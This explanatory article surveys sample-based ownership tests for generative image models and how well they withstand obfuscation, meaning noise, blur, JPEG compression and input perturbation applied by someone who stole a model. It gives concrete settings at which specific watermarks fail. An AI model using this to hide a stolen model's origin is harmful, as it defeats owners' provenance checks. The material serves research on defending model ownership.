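# Altering a stolen generative model's outputs to hide its origin, and how well ownership tests withstand it

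## What is a sample-based ownership test, and how might a thief try to defeat it?

A sample-based ownership test is a way to tell whether one generative model derives from another when only the suspected model's outputs are available. Typically, a company that has trained an expensive model (the target model) sees a rival offering a similar one (the suspect model) but cannot inspect it. The company collects pictures or text that the rival has released and searches them for traces of its own model. A rival that did steal the model can try to defeat the test by altering the samples before releasing them. Researchers call any change meant to hide a stolen model's origin "obfuscation".

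### Generative models

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a collection of data and then produces new items of the same kind, such as images, text or sound. Much of the research on sample-based tests uses image generators of one family, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a string of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator looks at a mixture of real training images and generated ones and estimates which are real, and each network improves by training against the other. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the score that a perfect discriminator would assign to an image x:

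$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Here p_r is the distribution of the training images and p_g is the distribution of the generator's images. If the two distributions are identical, the score is one half for every image and the generator has nothing left to learn. In practice, training stops before that point, and the owner then usually discards the discriminator and keeps the generator.

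Diffusion models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, are trained to predict and remove noise that the developer has added to real images. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, so the starting noise serves roughly the same purpose as the latent code.

A language model extends the user's opening text, called the prompt, one small piece (a token) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Blur and compression have no direct counterpart in text, so a thief who wants to disguise the stolen model's text has to reword it.

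No model reproduces its training data perfectly, and the errors differ from one model to the next. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) study the traces these errors leave in images, called natural fingerprints because nobody put them there. An owner can also deliberately plant a signal, called a watermark.

### Two routes of theft

In physical theft, someone copies the target model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Hu and Pang, in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing* (2025), say this usually happens through malware or insiders with authorised access. The copy is identical to the original, so it gives the same image for the same latent code.

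In model extraction, a thief collects samples from the target model and trains a new model on them, which requires no break-in. In their 2021 experiments, Hu and Pang extracted two GANs this way with about 50,000 generated images each, assuming the thief did not know how the owner had built the model. The images could come from queries to a public service or from a batch the owner had published. Collecting many more did little to bring the copy closer to the original training data, because the copy learns the target generator's output, including its flaws. These inherited flaws limit the copy's quality, but they are also almost all the owner can test for, since an extracted model shares no weights with the target.

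Companies are now in dispute over extraction, mostly of language models, where it is usually called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A similar accusation against Alibaba followed, covering more than 28.8 million interactions between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who extracted reasoning that its models normally withhold, without breaking its encryption or compromising a database. OpenAI tied part of that campaign to people associated with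 Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link. These accusations all concern traffic on the accuser's own service, whereas a sample-based test examines the outputs of the rival's model.

Documented cases of physical theft are harder to find for image models. The nearest is probably *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, which records a report that Stable Diffusion leaked on the message board 4chan in August 2022, before its release date. It is a weak example of theft for profit because the developer intended to release the model openly.

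Whether extraction is theft is open to dispute. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, which laboratories routinely apply to their own models, but objects to rivals using it without permission. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Technical papers mostly skip this question and count any model as stolen if somebody derived it from the target without the owner's consent. A test on samples could show, at most, that the model was derived from the target.

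### Why the owner sees only samples

*Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of access to a suspect model. With white-box access, the examiner can read the weights. With black-box access, the examiner chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. With box-free access, the examiner sees only outputs and has no control over the inputs. Sample-based tests use box-free access.

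White-box access would make physical theft easy to prove, but a rival accused of theft has little reason to hand over the weights. A black-box test does not need them. The owner trains the target model to give a hidden response, such as stamping a company logo on the image when it receives one particular latent code, and then sends that code to the suspect model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What can Discriminator do?*, explain why this fails for many image generators. A service that produces faces at random does not need to accept latent codes from its users, so the thief's server draws the code itself and the owner's code never reaches the model. Services that take a written prompt give the owner more control over the input, though the thief can still change the prompt before passing it on.

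A thief who sells a model's samples to the public cannot easily keep them from the owner. The owner can request samples from the rival's service like any customer or, as Fei and colleagues note, gather them from social networks and elsewhere on the internet. Huang and colleagues add that the owner's requests are equivalent to those of ordinary users, so the thief cannot single them out. However, the thief has a chance to alter every sample before it reaches the owner.

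### Missed thefts and false accusations

A test can fail by missing a stolen model (a missed detection) or by flagging an honest one (a false detection). An honest model is one trained independently of the target. Almost every test has a threshold, and moving it makes one error less common and the other more common.

The trade is easiest to see with a watermark, where the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the watermark is a string of n bits, and the owner claims an image if at least T of them match. An unrelated image matches each bit with probability one half, like a coin toss, so Fei and colleagues calculate the probability of a false detection as

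$$P_f = \sum_{k=T}^{n} \binom{n}{k} 0.5^n$$

Raising the threshold T makes accidental matches rarer, but it also makes genuine watermarks that have been damaged fail the test more often. With 100 bits, keeping the rates of accidental matches and missed watermarks both down to one in 10,000 requires the owner's decoder to read at least 83% of the bits correctly. If an alteration lowers the decoder's accuracy below 83%, the test can no longer keep both error rates that low, even if most of the watermark survives.

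The false accusation rate of a test that relies on natural fingerprints can't be calculated from chance, so it has to be measured on honest models. GAN-Guards, the test that Hu and Pang propose, uses a classifier trained to tell samples of stolen models from samples of honest ones. They tried it on honest models chosen to be difficult. One had the same architecture as the target and was trained on a separate third of the same image collection. Another was trained on exactly the same images as the target and differed only in its random starting point. A test that flags this second model has detected shared training data, which is a separate complaint from model theft.

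Obfuscation aims to cause missed detections. The owner can respond by lowering the threshold, but this risks more false accusations. The owner also can't treat signs of alteration as evidence of guilt, because honest companies compress and resize their pictures before publishing them too.

### Where the thief can intervene

Hu and Pang sort obfuscation into four types, according to what the thief changes.

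Input perturbation changes the model's input. In the experiments, the thief's system ignores the latent code the user sends and draws a fresh one. This defeats any test that depends on a secret input, but has no effect on a test that uses only samples, because ordinary samples already come from random codes.

Overwriting means embedding a new watermark on top of the owner's, so that a test can no longer read the original correctly. It affects only tests that look for a planted signal.

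A thief can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on other data. This shifts its weights and therefore all its later outputs. More drastically, the thief can train a new model on the stolen model's samples, in effect a second round of extraction. Both methods take computing time, and fine-tuning also requires a suitable dataset.

Output perturbation changes the samples after generation and leaves the model unchanged. Hu and Pang tried random noise, a smoothing filter, blur and JPEG compression; Yao and Juarez used noise, blur, JPEG compression and resizing. It is the main subject of what follows. In its simple forms, output perturbation needs almost no resources, works equally well on a copied model and an extracted one, and directly alters the only evidence the owner has. A thief can also combine it with the other types, for instance by extracting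 a model and then blurring the new model's outputs.

### What the thief knows about the test

A thief who blurs every image slightly, without knowing how the owner's classifier works, poses a different threat from one who changes exactly the pixels it relies on. Yao and Juarez distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. They study attribution, in which a system must identify which of several candidate models produced an image, but the levels also apply to ownership tests with some adjustment.

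An attacker at the lowest level knows nothing about the test and can only apply generic processing such as noise or compression. An attacker at the middle level has no access to the test but knows which candidate models it chooses among and can sample from them. This is enough to train a surrogate, an imitation of the owner's classifier, and find changes that fool it, which may also fool the original. An attacker at the highest level has the whole test, including the step that extracts the fingerprint from the image, and can calculate how to change each pixel to lower the score. Yao and Juarez consider this less common but realistic if the owner publishes the test or an insider leaks it.

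They also distinguish removal from forgery. Removal means altering an image so that the system no longer attributes it to its true source. Forgery means getting the system to attribute it to a particular wrong source, which is usually harder and which, in their scheme, an attacker who knows nothing cannot do. In an ownership test whose only verdicts are stolen and honest, the two goals are the same, because a sample that no longer counts as stolen counts as honest.

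The middle level fits model theft least well. A thief knows the target model, but probably not which honest models the owner used for comparison. Yao and Juarez mention an attacker in roughly this position, who trains a surrogate on the target's outputs and some substitute for the other models' outputs. They expect this attacker to do worse than one with the full list of candidates, but did not test this. They also assume that the attacker can only request samples from the generator, whereas a thief who has copied the model itself has its weights. Their results do not cover any extra help the weights might give.

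Papers in this field use "adaptive attack" for obfuscation designed with some knowledge of the test, but how much knowledge varies widely. The adaptive thief in Hu and Pang's experiments understands the principle of GAN-Guards but cannot see or query the classifier, which the owner keeps confidential. This thief responds mainly by sacrificing image quality. Surviving such an attack is weak evidence that the test would withstand a thief who has a copy of it.

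### How much damage the thief can afford

A thief could defeat any ownership test by releasing random noise, but nobody would pay for the output. Huang and colleagues define the thief's goal as escaping identification while keeping performance similar to the original model's. Hu and Pang note that a thief whose images are poor would lose market share to the legitimate owner. Every result about obfuscation should therefore include a measure of how much sample quality fell.

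Four measures of image quality recur. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images using the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from them, and a lower value means they are more alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two versions of an image in brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses in decibels how small the pixel errors are relative to the largest possible pixel value, so higher is better. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network represents two images, and lower is better. It tracks human judgement better than pixel error does.

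Hu and Pang report in their 2021 paper that starting from an extracted model improved the FID of a generator of classroom pictures from 20.34 to 16.47. To keep edits invisible, Yao and Juarez kept LPIPS below 0.05 and PSNR above 35 decibels. The PSNR limit corresponds to a typical pixel error of less than 2% of the full brightness range.

A thief can probably alter images somewhat more than experiments with invisible edits allow. SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS measure damage by comparing the altered image with the unaltered one, but the thief's customers never see the unaltered one and only need to find the picture good enough to buy. They may take a slight softness for the ordinary look of the product, even if it would count as visible damage in a laboratory comparison.

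## How does a classifier decide from a batch of samples that a model was stolen?

Hu and Pang's ownership test, GAN-Guards, uses a classifier that labels each of the suspect model's images as coming from a stolen model or a legitimate one. The owner runs it on 1,000 images and counts the labels. Training the classifier is the hard part, because the owner has to do it before there is any suspect to examine.

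### Building the classifier

In their main experiment, Hu and Pang used FFHQ, a public collection of 70,000 portrait photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained the target model on 20,000 of these. It was an SNGAN, a fairly small GAN design from 2018. The owner then goes through four steps:

1. Imitate a thief. The owner draws 50,000 images from the target model and trains a new GAN on them, called the substitute model.
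2. Train an independent model on another 20,000 photographs, none of which the target model used.
3. Label the evidence. The owner draws 100,000 images from the target model and 100,000 from the substitute and labels them all "stolen", then draws 200,000 from the independent model and labels them "honest".
4. Train a classifier on the resulting 400,000 images. Hu and Pang used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that had already learned general visual features from a large photo collection.

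The target model's images represent physical theft, and the substitute's represent model extraction. Without the substitute's images, the classifier might learn to rely on details that a copied model reproduces but an extracted one loses.

The independent model has the same architecture as the target and is trained on the same kind of photograph, so the classifier can't succeed by telling faces from churches or one GAN design from another. However, half of the "stolen" images come from a model trained on generated images, and none of the "honest" ones do, so the classifier could partly learn the signs of training on generated images in general. The target's own images limit this, because they are also labeled "stolen" and the target was trained on photographs. But the honest suspects in the experiments were all trained on photographs, so it is unclear how the test would treat a model trained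 on a third company's generated images.

To judge a suspect model, the owner collects m of its images and calculates the confidence score:

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} o_i$$

Here o_i is 1 if the classifier labels image i as stolen and 0 if it labels it as honest. Hu and Pang set m to 1,000 and the decision threshold to 90%, so about 900 of the images must be labeled "stolen" before the owner declares a theft. The score is the share of images labeled "stolen", not, despite its name, the probability that the model was stolen. A score of 95% means that 950 of the 1,000 images got that label, and an image that barely got it counts as much as a clear case.

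### Why an extracted model should resemble its source

GAN-Guards assumes that stolen models share traits with the target that honest models lack. This is trivially true of a physical copy, but an extracted model has its own weights and may have a different architecture.

The best evidence that an extracted model still resembles its target comes from Hu and Pang's 2021 extraction experiments. They trained an SNGAN on photographs of celebrities and then extracted it with a second SNGAN. The second model's images were closer to the target's images (FID 5.34) than to the photographs (FID 17.32). The target itself scored 7.60 against the photographs, so the copy was closer to the target than the target was to the photographs. The main GAN-Guards experiment shows the same pattern more strongly. In an earlier version of that study, Hu and Pang's *Ownership Protection of Generative Adversarial Networks*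 (2023), the extracted model had an FID of 3.13 against the target and 27.60 against the photographs.

Among other things, the copy inherits the target's bias toward common types of images. In 2021, Hu and Pang sorted the celebrity photographs into 30 groups by visual similarity and checked how often each model produced images from each group. The target produced too many images from the largest groups and too few from the smallest, and the extracted models exaggerated both errors. This bias would be weak evidence of theft by itself, because a GAN that wasn't stolen may well produce too few rare faces too. GAN-Guards also can't measure these proportions directly, because its classifier scores each image separately.

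Hu and Pang do not identify the traits their classifier uses. They took the 2,048 numbers that the network computes for each image just before its decision and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Images from the copied and extracted models overlapped, and a clear gap separated them from images from honest models. The plot confirms that the classifier separates the two classes, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on skin texture, face shape or something no person would notice. As a result, nobody can say in advance which alterations to a stolen model's outputs would remove the traits.

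Two studies give reason to expect that some traits exist. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) trained a classifier to name the GAN behind an image from its natural fingerprint alone. Generators have improved greatly since then, but they still leave traces. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) trained a classifier to tell current generators' images from real ones, and on ordinary colour images its accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing for every generator tested. An ownership test is harder because it has to separate two generators that may have learned from very similar photographs.

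The classifier also has to work on models it was not trained on, and natural fingerprints have a mixed record there. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, retrained the 2018 classifier to separate real images from generated ones. Its accuracy fell to about 50% on GANs it had not seen in training. In GAN-Guards, the owner trains the classifier on only one honest model and one substitute, so almost any real suspect will be new to it.

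### How well it works on unaltered samples

The main experiment tested four suspect models: a physical copy of the target, an extracted model and two honest models. Hu and Pang trained the extracted and honest models separately from the models used to build the classifier. With the threshold at 90%, GAN-Guards classified all four suspects correctly.

One honest model shares the target's 20,000 training photographs, and GAN-Guards classified it as honest. This result is the most informative because it suggests that the classifier detects something specific to one training run and the models derived from it.

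The thief's choice of architecture also made little difference. Hu and Pang extracted the SNGAN target using PGGAN and StyleGAN, and the test flagged both results as stolen although the classifier had trained only on SNGAN images. The 2023 version repeats the whole experiment with a StyleGAN target, and again with photographs of churches. The test correctly classified every suspect model whose samples and weights the thief had not altered.

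These results are strong, but the "100% accuracy" in the main experiment is based on only four models. Testing 1,000 images from each model measures that model's score precisely, but gives little information about how much scores would vary across many models that weren't stolen. The images are also very small by current standards, and all the models are GANs.

Extraction is probably easiest to detect when the copy inherits a lot from the original model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a test for the same kind of derivation that works on text-to-image models, among others, and warns that it may be less reliable when the teacher has only limited influence on the student. That test uses the student's weights, and a test based only on samples would presumably lose at least as much reliability.

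### Using the GAN's own discriminator

Huang and colleagues start from the target's discriminator rather than training a separate classifier. The discriminator already processed the target generator's images throughout training.

The closer a discriminator comes to scoring every image at one half, the less its task requires it to keep useful information about images. Huang and colleagues therefore also train the discriminator to reconstruct the latent code that produced each generated image. They reward a high correlation between the true and reconstructed codes, because simply penalizing squared errors made training very unstable.

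After training, the owner adjusts the discriminator so that it maps the target's images into a small ball. The network φ, with weights W, converts an image x into a point in a space of many dimensions. The owner fixes a centre c and looks for the weights and the radius R that minimise

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\ \lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\}$$

over n images from the target. The first term shrinks the ball, the second penalises images that fall outside it, and ν sets the balance between them. Images from a physical copy should land in the ball as often as the target's own. Images from other models should tend to land further out.

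The owner then compares a batch of 500 suspect images with images from the target and calculates the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a random suspect image lies further from the centre than a random image from the target. An AUC of 50% means that the network can't distinguish the two batches, and Huang and colleagues declare theft when the AUC is below 60%. Identical models scored under 53% in their main tests. Models with different architectures scored above 70%, and models trained on different images scored above 75%. Models that differed only in their random starting point scored around 60%, which is at the threshold.

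Huang and colleagues infer theft from the absence of a difference, whereas GAN-Guards infers it from a shared trait. With their method, the owner needs neither an honest model nor a substitute for comparison. But the network trains only on the target's images, so it isn't trained to treat an extracted model's slightly different images as stolen.

To compare the two tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Hu and Pang converted the AUC into a confidence score:

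$$C = 1 - 2\,\lvert \mathrm{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

Both tests identified the physical copy, but the discriminator test gave the extracted model a lower score than GAN-Guards did. The conversion between AUC and confidence score is slightly unfair to Huang and colleagues because the thresholds differ. Their AUC threshold of 60% corresponds to a confidence score of 80%, while Hu and Pang required a score of 90%, which corresponds to an AUC of 55%. A suspect model with an AUC of 57% would therefore be judged stolen under the first threshold but not the second.

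### Planting a mark

The other two designs look for a watermark. Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, developed the black-box test in which a special latent code makes the generator print a logo. To make that code, the owner takes an ordinary code z and replaces some of its entries with a constant c:

$$x_w = z \odot b + c\,(1-b)$$

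Each zero in the binary string b marks an entry of the input code to replace. Ong and colleagues replaced five entries with −10. Ordinary entries come from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so no ordinary user would send such a code by chance. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the special code and measures the SSIM between the returned logo and the original. A value above 0.75 counts as a match, and the protected GANs scored between 0.90 and 0.97.

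Black-box tests remain popular. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) presents an ownership test for text-to-image models. The test assumes the owner can either submit prompts of their choice or inspect the suspect model directly.

Yu and colleagues put the mark in the training data instead. One neural network, the encoder, hides the same 100-bit string in every training image, too faintly for people to see. The owner then trains the generative model on these images in the usual way. The model's outputs also contain the string, which a second network, the decoder, can read. The decoder recovered at least 98% of the bits from most of the models they tried, and 93% in the worst case. They count an image as a match if more than 75% of its bits agree with the string, which would happen by chance with an unrelated image less than once in a million times.

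Some marks hidden in training images do not pass into a model trained on them. With two older techniques for hiding data in JPEG files, only about half the decoded bits were correct, which is no better than chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that a GAN copies only patterns that its discriminator can detect, and that marks made by a neural network are of this kind.

In Hu and Pang's main experiment, both watermarks identified the physical copy but missed the extracted model. They also flagged the honest model trained on the target's photographs, because the training procedure embeds the mark.

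The logo watermark fails against extraction because a thief who queries the target with ordinary latent codes gets images without the logo. The logo therefore never enters the extracted model's training set, and the thief can remove the watermark without knowing it exists.

The hidden string should have done better, since every image the thief collects contains it. Hu and Pang's explanation is that extraction severely damages planted marks. This does not hold for some newer watermarks. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if it reappears in models trained on marked images. *BitMark* (2025) reports a radioactive watermark for image generators that build a picture piece by piece. The watermark carried over even to a diffusion model trained on those generators' outputs.

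*SERUM* (2026) describes a mark planted in a diffusion model's own images. The researchers further trained other image generators on marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked images found the mark in 52% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the training method. Even the lowest rate would be convincing over a batch. If it applies to each image separately, the detector would flag about 520 images in 1,000, compared with about 10 from an unmarked model. The experiments adapted existing models, so they do not show how well the mark would survive in a model that a thief trains from scratch.

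### What each test costs the owner

GAN-Guards does not modify the target model, so the FID listed for it in Hu and Pang's comparison is that of an unprotected model. The other three tests change the target's training, which can lower the quality of its images.

| Test | What the owner has to do | FID on FFHQ | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Guards (Hu and Pang) | Train two more GANs and a classifier | 20.27 | 11.62 |
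| Discriminator (Huang and colleagues) | Add a task during training, then retrain the discriminator | not measured | 44.45 |
| Logo (Ong and colleagues) | Train the generator to respond to a special code | 20.13 | not measured |
| Hidden string (Yu and colleagues) | Mark every training image, then train the model on them | 26.41 | not measured |

An FID of 44.45 instead of 11.62 is a very large loss of image quality. Hu and Pang blame the discriminator's extra task, which they say makes training unstable. Huang and colleagues report that the same task does not degrade the images. Both may be right about their own set-ups, because a training setting that suits one GAN can easily make another's training fail. Hu and Pang ran the published code and picked the best result from the training run, so they seem to have tested the method fairly. But the 44.45 figure covers only one target model and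 comes from a competing team.

The hidden string also reduced image quality more in Hu and Pang's tests. It raised the FID by about 6, while the largest increase that Yu and colleagues found was 3.75. Small image size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues saw an increase of only 0.55 on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

In Hu and Pang's comparison, adding the logo did not measurably reduce the quality of the model's outputs. In one of Ong and colleagues' tests, the protected model had a slightly better FID than the unprotected one (24.83 against 26.54, where lower is better). But training the model to reproduce the logo more exactly can reduce quality. When Ong and colleagues gave the logo a hundred times as much weight in training, its similarity to the original rose from 0.926 to 0.982, but the FID worsened from 25.88 to 47.38.

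GAN-Guards has a drawback that these comparisons leave out. The owner needs a second set of photographs for the independent model, and any photographs held back for it can't improve the target. Hu and Pang computed FID against different photographs in their two studies, so the results allow only a rough estimate of the effect. An SNGAN trained on all of CelebA reached an FID of 7.60, while the GAN-Guards target, trained on less than a third of it, reached 11.62. For the church photographs the difference was negligible (12.72 against 12.96). An owner who can find similar photographs elsewhere avoids the problem.

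GAN-Guards can protect a model that is already finished, or even one that has already been stolen. The hidden string and the discriminator's extra task, by contrast, must be in place when training starts, and the logo requires at least some further training. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) does the same as GAN-Guards for diffusion models. It leaves the target model unchanged, so FID is unaffected, and tests the suspect with a private set of evidence images. Like related methods, it relies on the fact that diffusion models tend to reconstruct their training images more accurately than other images. Measuring this requires running the suspect model on images the owner chooses, so a collection of released samples is not enough.

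### Each test should have its own weak point

Since the four tests rely on different evidence, an alteration that ruins one may leave another unharmed. Their mechanisms suggest some fairly specific predictions.

The logo should be the easiest to defeat, since perturbing the input is enough. If the owner's code survives the perturbation, though, the logo should be the hardest to blur away, because it is a large, bold shape that mild noise or compression should barely affect.

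The opposite should hold for the hidden string. It is in every image, whatever the latent code, but it consists of changes too small to see, and light noise or compression makes changes of roughly the same size. The decoder should therefore start to misread bits well before a customer notices any damage.

The discriminator test is inherently vulnerable to altered outputs, because it finds theft only when the discriminator can't distinguish the suspect's images from the target's, and any alteration adds a difference it could detect. Noise and blur should both raise the AUC above 50%, towards a verdict of honest. How quickly the AUC rises depends on which features the discriminator uses. Huang and colleagues believe that it has learned high-level features of the images, which small changes to pixels barely affect.

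GAN-Guards is the hardest to predict. An alteration helps the thief only if it moves images across the classifier's boundary between stolen and honest, and blurring an image does not necessarily make it look more like the honest model's output. Blur and compression should quickly erase the classifier's evidence if it relies on fine texture, but should do little if it relies on the shape and arrangement of faces. The 2026 work on telling real images from generated ones gives some reason for optimism, because classifiers still succeeded on versions of the images that left out low-level detail. However, the researchers trained a new classifier for each version, while the GAN-Guards owner has a single classifier trained only on unaltered images. Its response to altered images would have to be tested.

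## How much do noise, blur and compression weaken the test?

GAN-Guards recognised every stolen model in Hu and Pang's experiments with noise, blur and JPEG compression, while noise alone defeated two of the three rival tests. How much this should reassure owners depends on the strength of the edits, and the published settings need some interpretation.

### What each edit does to an image

Adding noise means adding a small random number to every pixel. Large features such as a cheek or a church wall survive this well because they cover many pixels, and the random errors mostly cancel out over the area. A faint pattern that changes from one pixel to the next doesn't benefit from this averaging, so noise of similar size hides it, although the pattern is still in the image.

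Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur, the weight of a pixel at distance d is proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/2s^2}$$

where s is the width of the blur. With a width of half a pixel, each pixel keeps about 62% of its own value and takes most of the rest from its four nearest neighbours. Alternating stripes one pixel wide lose about 43% of their contrast, while broad shapes only get slightly softer edges. So blur weakens a fine pattern, where noise only hides it.

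JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 standard patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns because people hardly notice their absence, and weak ones round to zero. Strong compression also adds a faint grid along the edges of the blocks.

Noise, blur and compression mostly damage an image's fine detail. According to Yu and colleagues, most detectors of generated images rely on low-level visual patterns or on mismatches in the high frequencies, which carry the finest detail. If GAN-Guards worked the same way, these edits should severely weaken it.

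### One edit at a time

Hu and Pang took 64-by-64-pixel images from a physical copy and from an extracted model, and applied one edit at a time: Gaussian noise, a Gaussian filter, a Gaussian blur or JPEG compression at quality 85. GAN-Guards scored all eight edited suspects above the 90% threshold and both honest models below it. It also made no mistakes when they repeated the experiment with church photographs, with a StyleGAN target and with celebrity photographs.

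The test classified all 32 edited suspects correctly, but they came from only four target models, so they are far from 32 independent trials. Hu and Pang also seem to have left the honest models' images unedited in this experiment. If so, it can't show whether editing might cause an honest model to be falsely accused.

Hu and Pang set the threshold at 90% to be cautious, but a lower one would also have worked. Any value between the highest score of their two honest models and the lowest score among their 14 stolen suspects, eight of which had edited outputs, would have classified all 16 correctly. An edit that lowered a stolen model's score to 85% would therefore evade the test as published, but the score might still be well above any honest model's.

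The four edits are only three distinct kinds, because a Gaussian filter and a Gaussian blur are the same operation. The filter was set to 0.4 and the blur to 0.5. If these are widths in pixels, both edits are mild. The two settings may not be on the same scale, since the filter damaged the logo watermark more than the blur did in a side test, despite its lower setting.

The noise setting is harder to interpret and matters more. Hu and Pang give it as 0.01, and their appendix describes the strength of the noise as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This is a common convention. The image-processing library skimage, for instance, adds noise with a variance of 0.01 by default. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is then 0.1, so the typical error is a tenth of the distance between black and white. The PSNR comes to

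$$10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.01} = 20\ \text{decibels}$$

if one ignores pixels that hit the ends of the scale. Yao and Juarez required at least 35 decibels for an edit to count as invisible, so anyone would see this noise. If 0.01 were the standard deviation instead, the PSNR would be 40 decibels and the noise would be practically invisible. The results of the rival tests help to settle which reading is right.

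### Why noise defeated the hidden string

In the physical copy, the hidden string survived the filter, the blur and the compression but not the noise. (In the extracted model, it was already unreadable before any edit.)

Yu and colleagues had themselves measured how well the string survives edits. They took 50,000 images from a marked ProGAN trained on celebrity faces at 128 by 128 pixels, gradually strengthened each edit and counted the bits that the decoder still read correctly. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. They repeated the test with a ProGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms. The table gives the strongest edits at which the decoder still read at least 75% of the bits correctly.

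| Edit | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Blur (width of the averaging window, in pixels) | 5 | 7 |
| JPEG quality (lower is stronger) | 50 | 30 |
| Cropping (pixels kept out of 128) | 86 | 108 |

JPEG compression at quality 85 is well within these limits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is twice the limit for faces, so the string should fail, and it did. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it should have survived easily. This supports reading Hu and Pang's figure as a variance, if both teams measured brightness on the same scale.

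The string survives edits better than one would expect of a mark made of invisible changes. Yu and colleagues report that the edits badly damaged the images before the decoder's accuracy came close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also ran the decoder on marked photographs that had never passed through a GAN. Outside the limits, accuracy fell even faster on these photographs than on the generated images, until there was little difference between the two. This suggests that accuracy drops because the decoder can't read the mark through heavy edits, rather than because the generator copies the mark imperfectly.

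A confidence score can make such a failure look more sudden than it is, because each image either matches the string or doesn't. If the test required 75% of the bits to be correct, and an edit lowered the share from 76% to 74% in every image, the confidence score would drop from 100% to zero.

### Why the logo survived

The logo watermark still identified the physical copy after all four edits. Hu and Pang applied each edit to a clean logo and measured its SSIM with the original. It was 0.84 after noise, 0.95 after compression, 0.97 after the filter and 0.99 after the blur, all above Ong and colleagues' threshold of 0.75. A stolen model's logo is slightly imperfect even before editing, so its values would probably be a little lower, but evidently still high enough to pass.

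Noise came closest to breaking the match, probably because a logo has large flat areas where any grain counts as structure that the original lacks. A person would still recognise the noisy logo at once.

When the thief's system drew a fresh latent code, the test failed completely because the logo never appeared. Customers get the same images they would have got without this attack, so image quality doesn't suffer, and a thief facing a logo watermark has no reason to use noise or blur.

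### Two verdicts on the discriminator test

On celebrity photographs, Hu and Pang found that adding noise to images from a physical copy made the discriminator test fail. As expected, drawing new latent codes did not affect the test.

Huang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about their own method. They edited 128-by-128-pixel images from DCGAN, a simple GAN, and strengthened each edit until they judged by eye that it was about to seriously damage the images. Then they measured the AUC. The table also converts each AUC into a confidence score with Hu and Pang's formula.

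| Edit | AUC, faces | AUC, bedrooms | Converted score, faces | Converted score, bedrooms | SSIM, faces | SSIM, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (0.05) | 56.41% | 55.93% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Blur (3-pixel window) | 57.16% | 57.24% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| JPEG (quality 60) | 54.90% | 56.77% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Cropping (15%) | 54.15% | 56.71% | 91.7% | 86.6% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

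Every AUC is below 60%, so the test survives all eight cases under Huang and colleagues' own rule. It would fail six of them under Hu and Pang's rule, which requires a score of 90%. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from the choice of threshold.

The strength of the noise probably explains some of the rest. If the 0.05 in the table is a standard deviation, Hu and Pang's noise had twice the standard deviation. They also used smaller images and a target model whose quality had suffered badly from the discriminator's extra task. The discriminator may have suffered too.

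The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' belief that the discriminator relies on high-level features. Blur raised the stolen model's figure to about 57%, more than halfway from that of an unedited copy (under 53%) to that of an honest model with a different random starting point (around 60%). They tested each edit separately, so a combination might well make the stolen model pass as honest.

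### All four edits at once

Hu and Pang also tested GAN-Guards against combinations of their edits at three strengths. The strong setting applies all four edits from the main experiment together.

| | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, as a variance | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Noise, as a standard deviation | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
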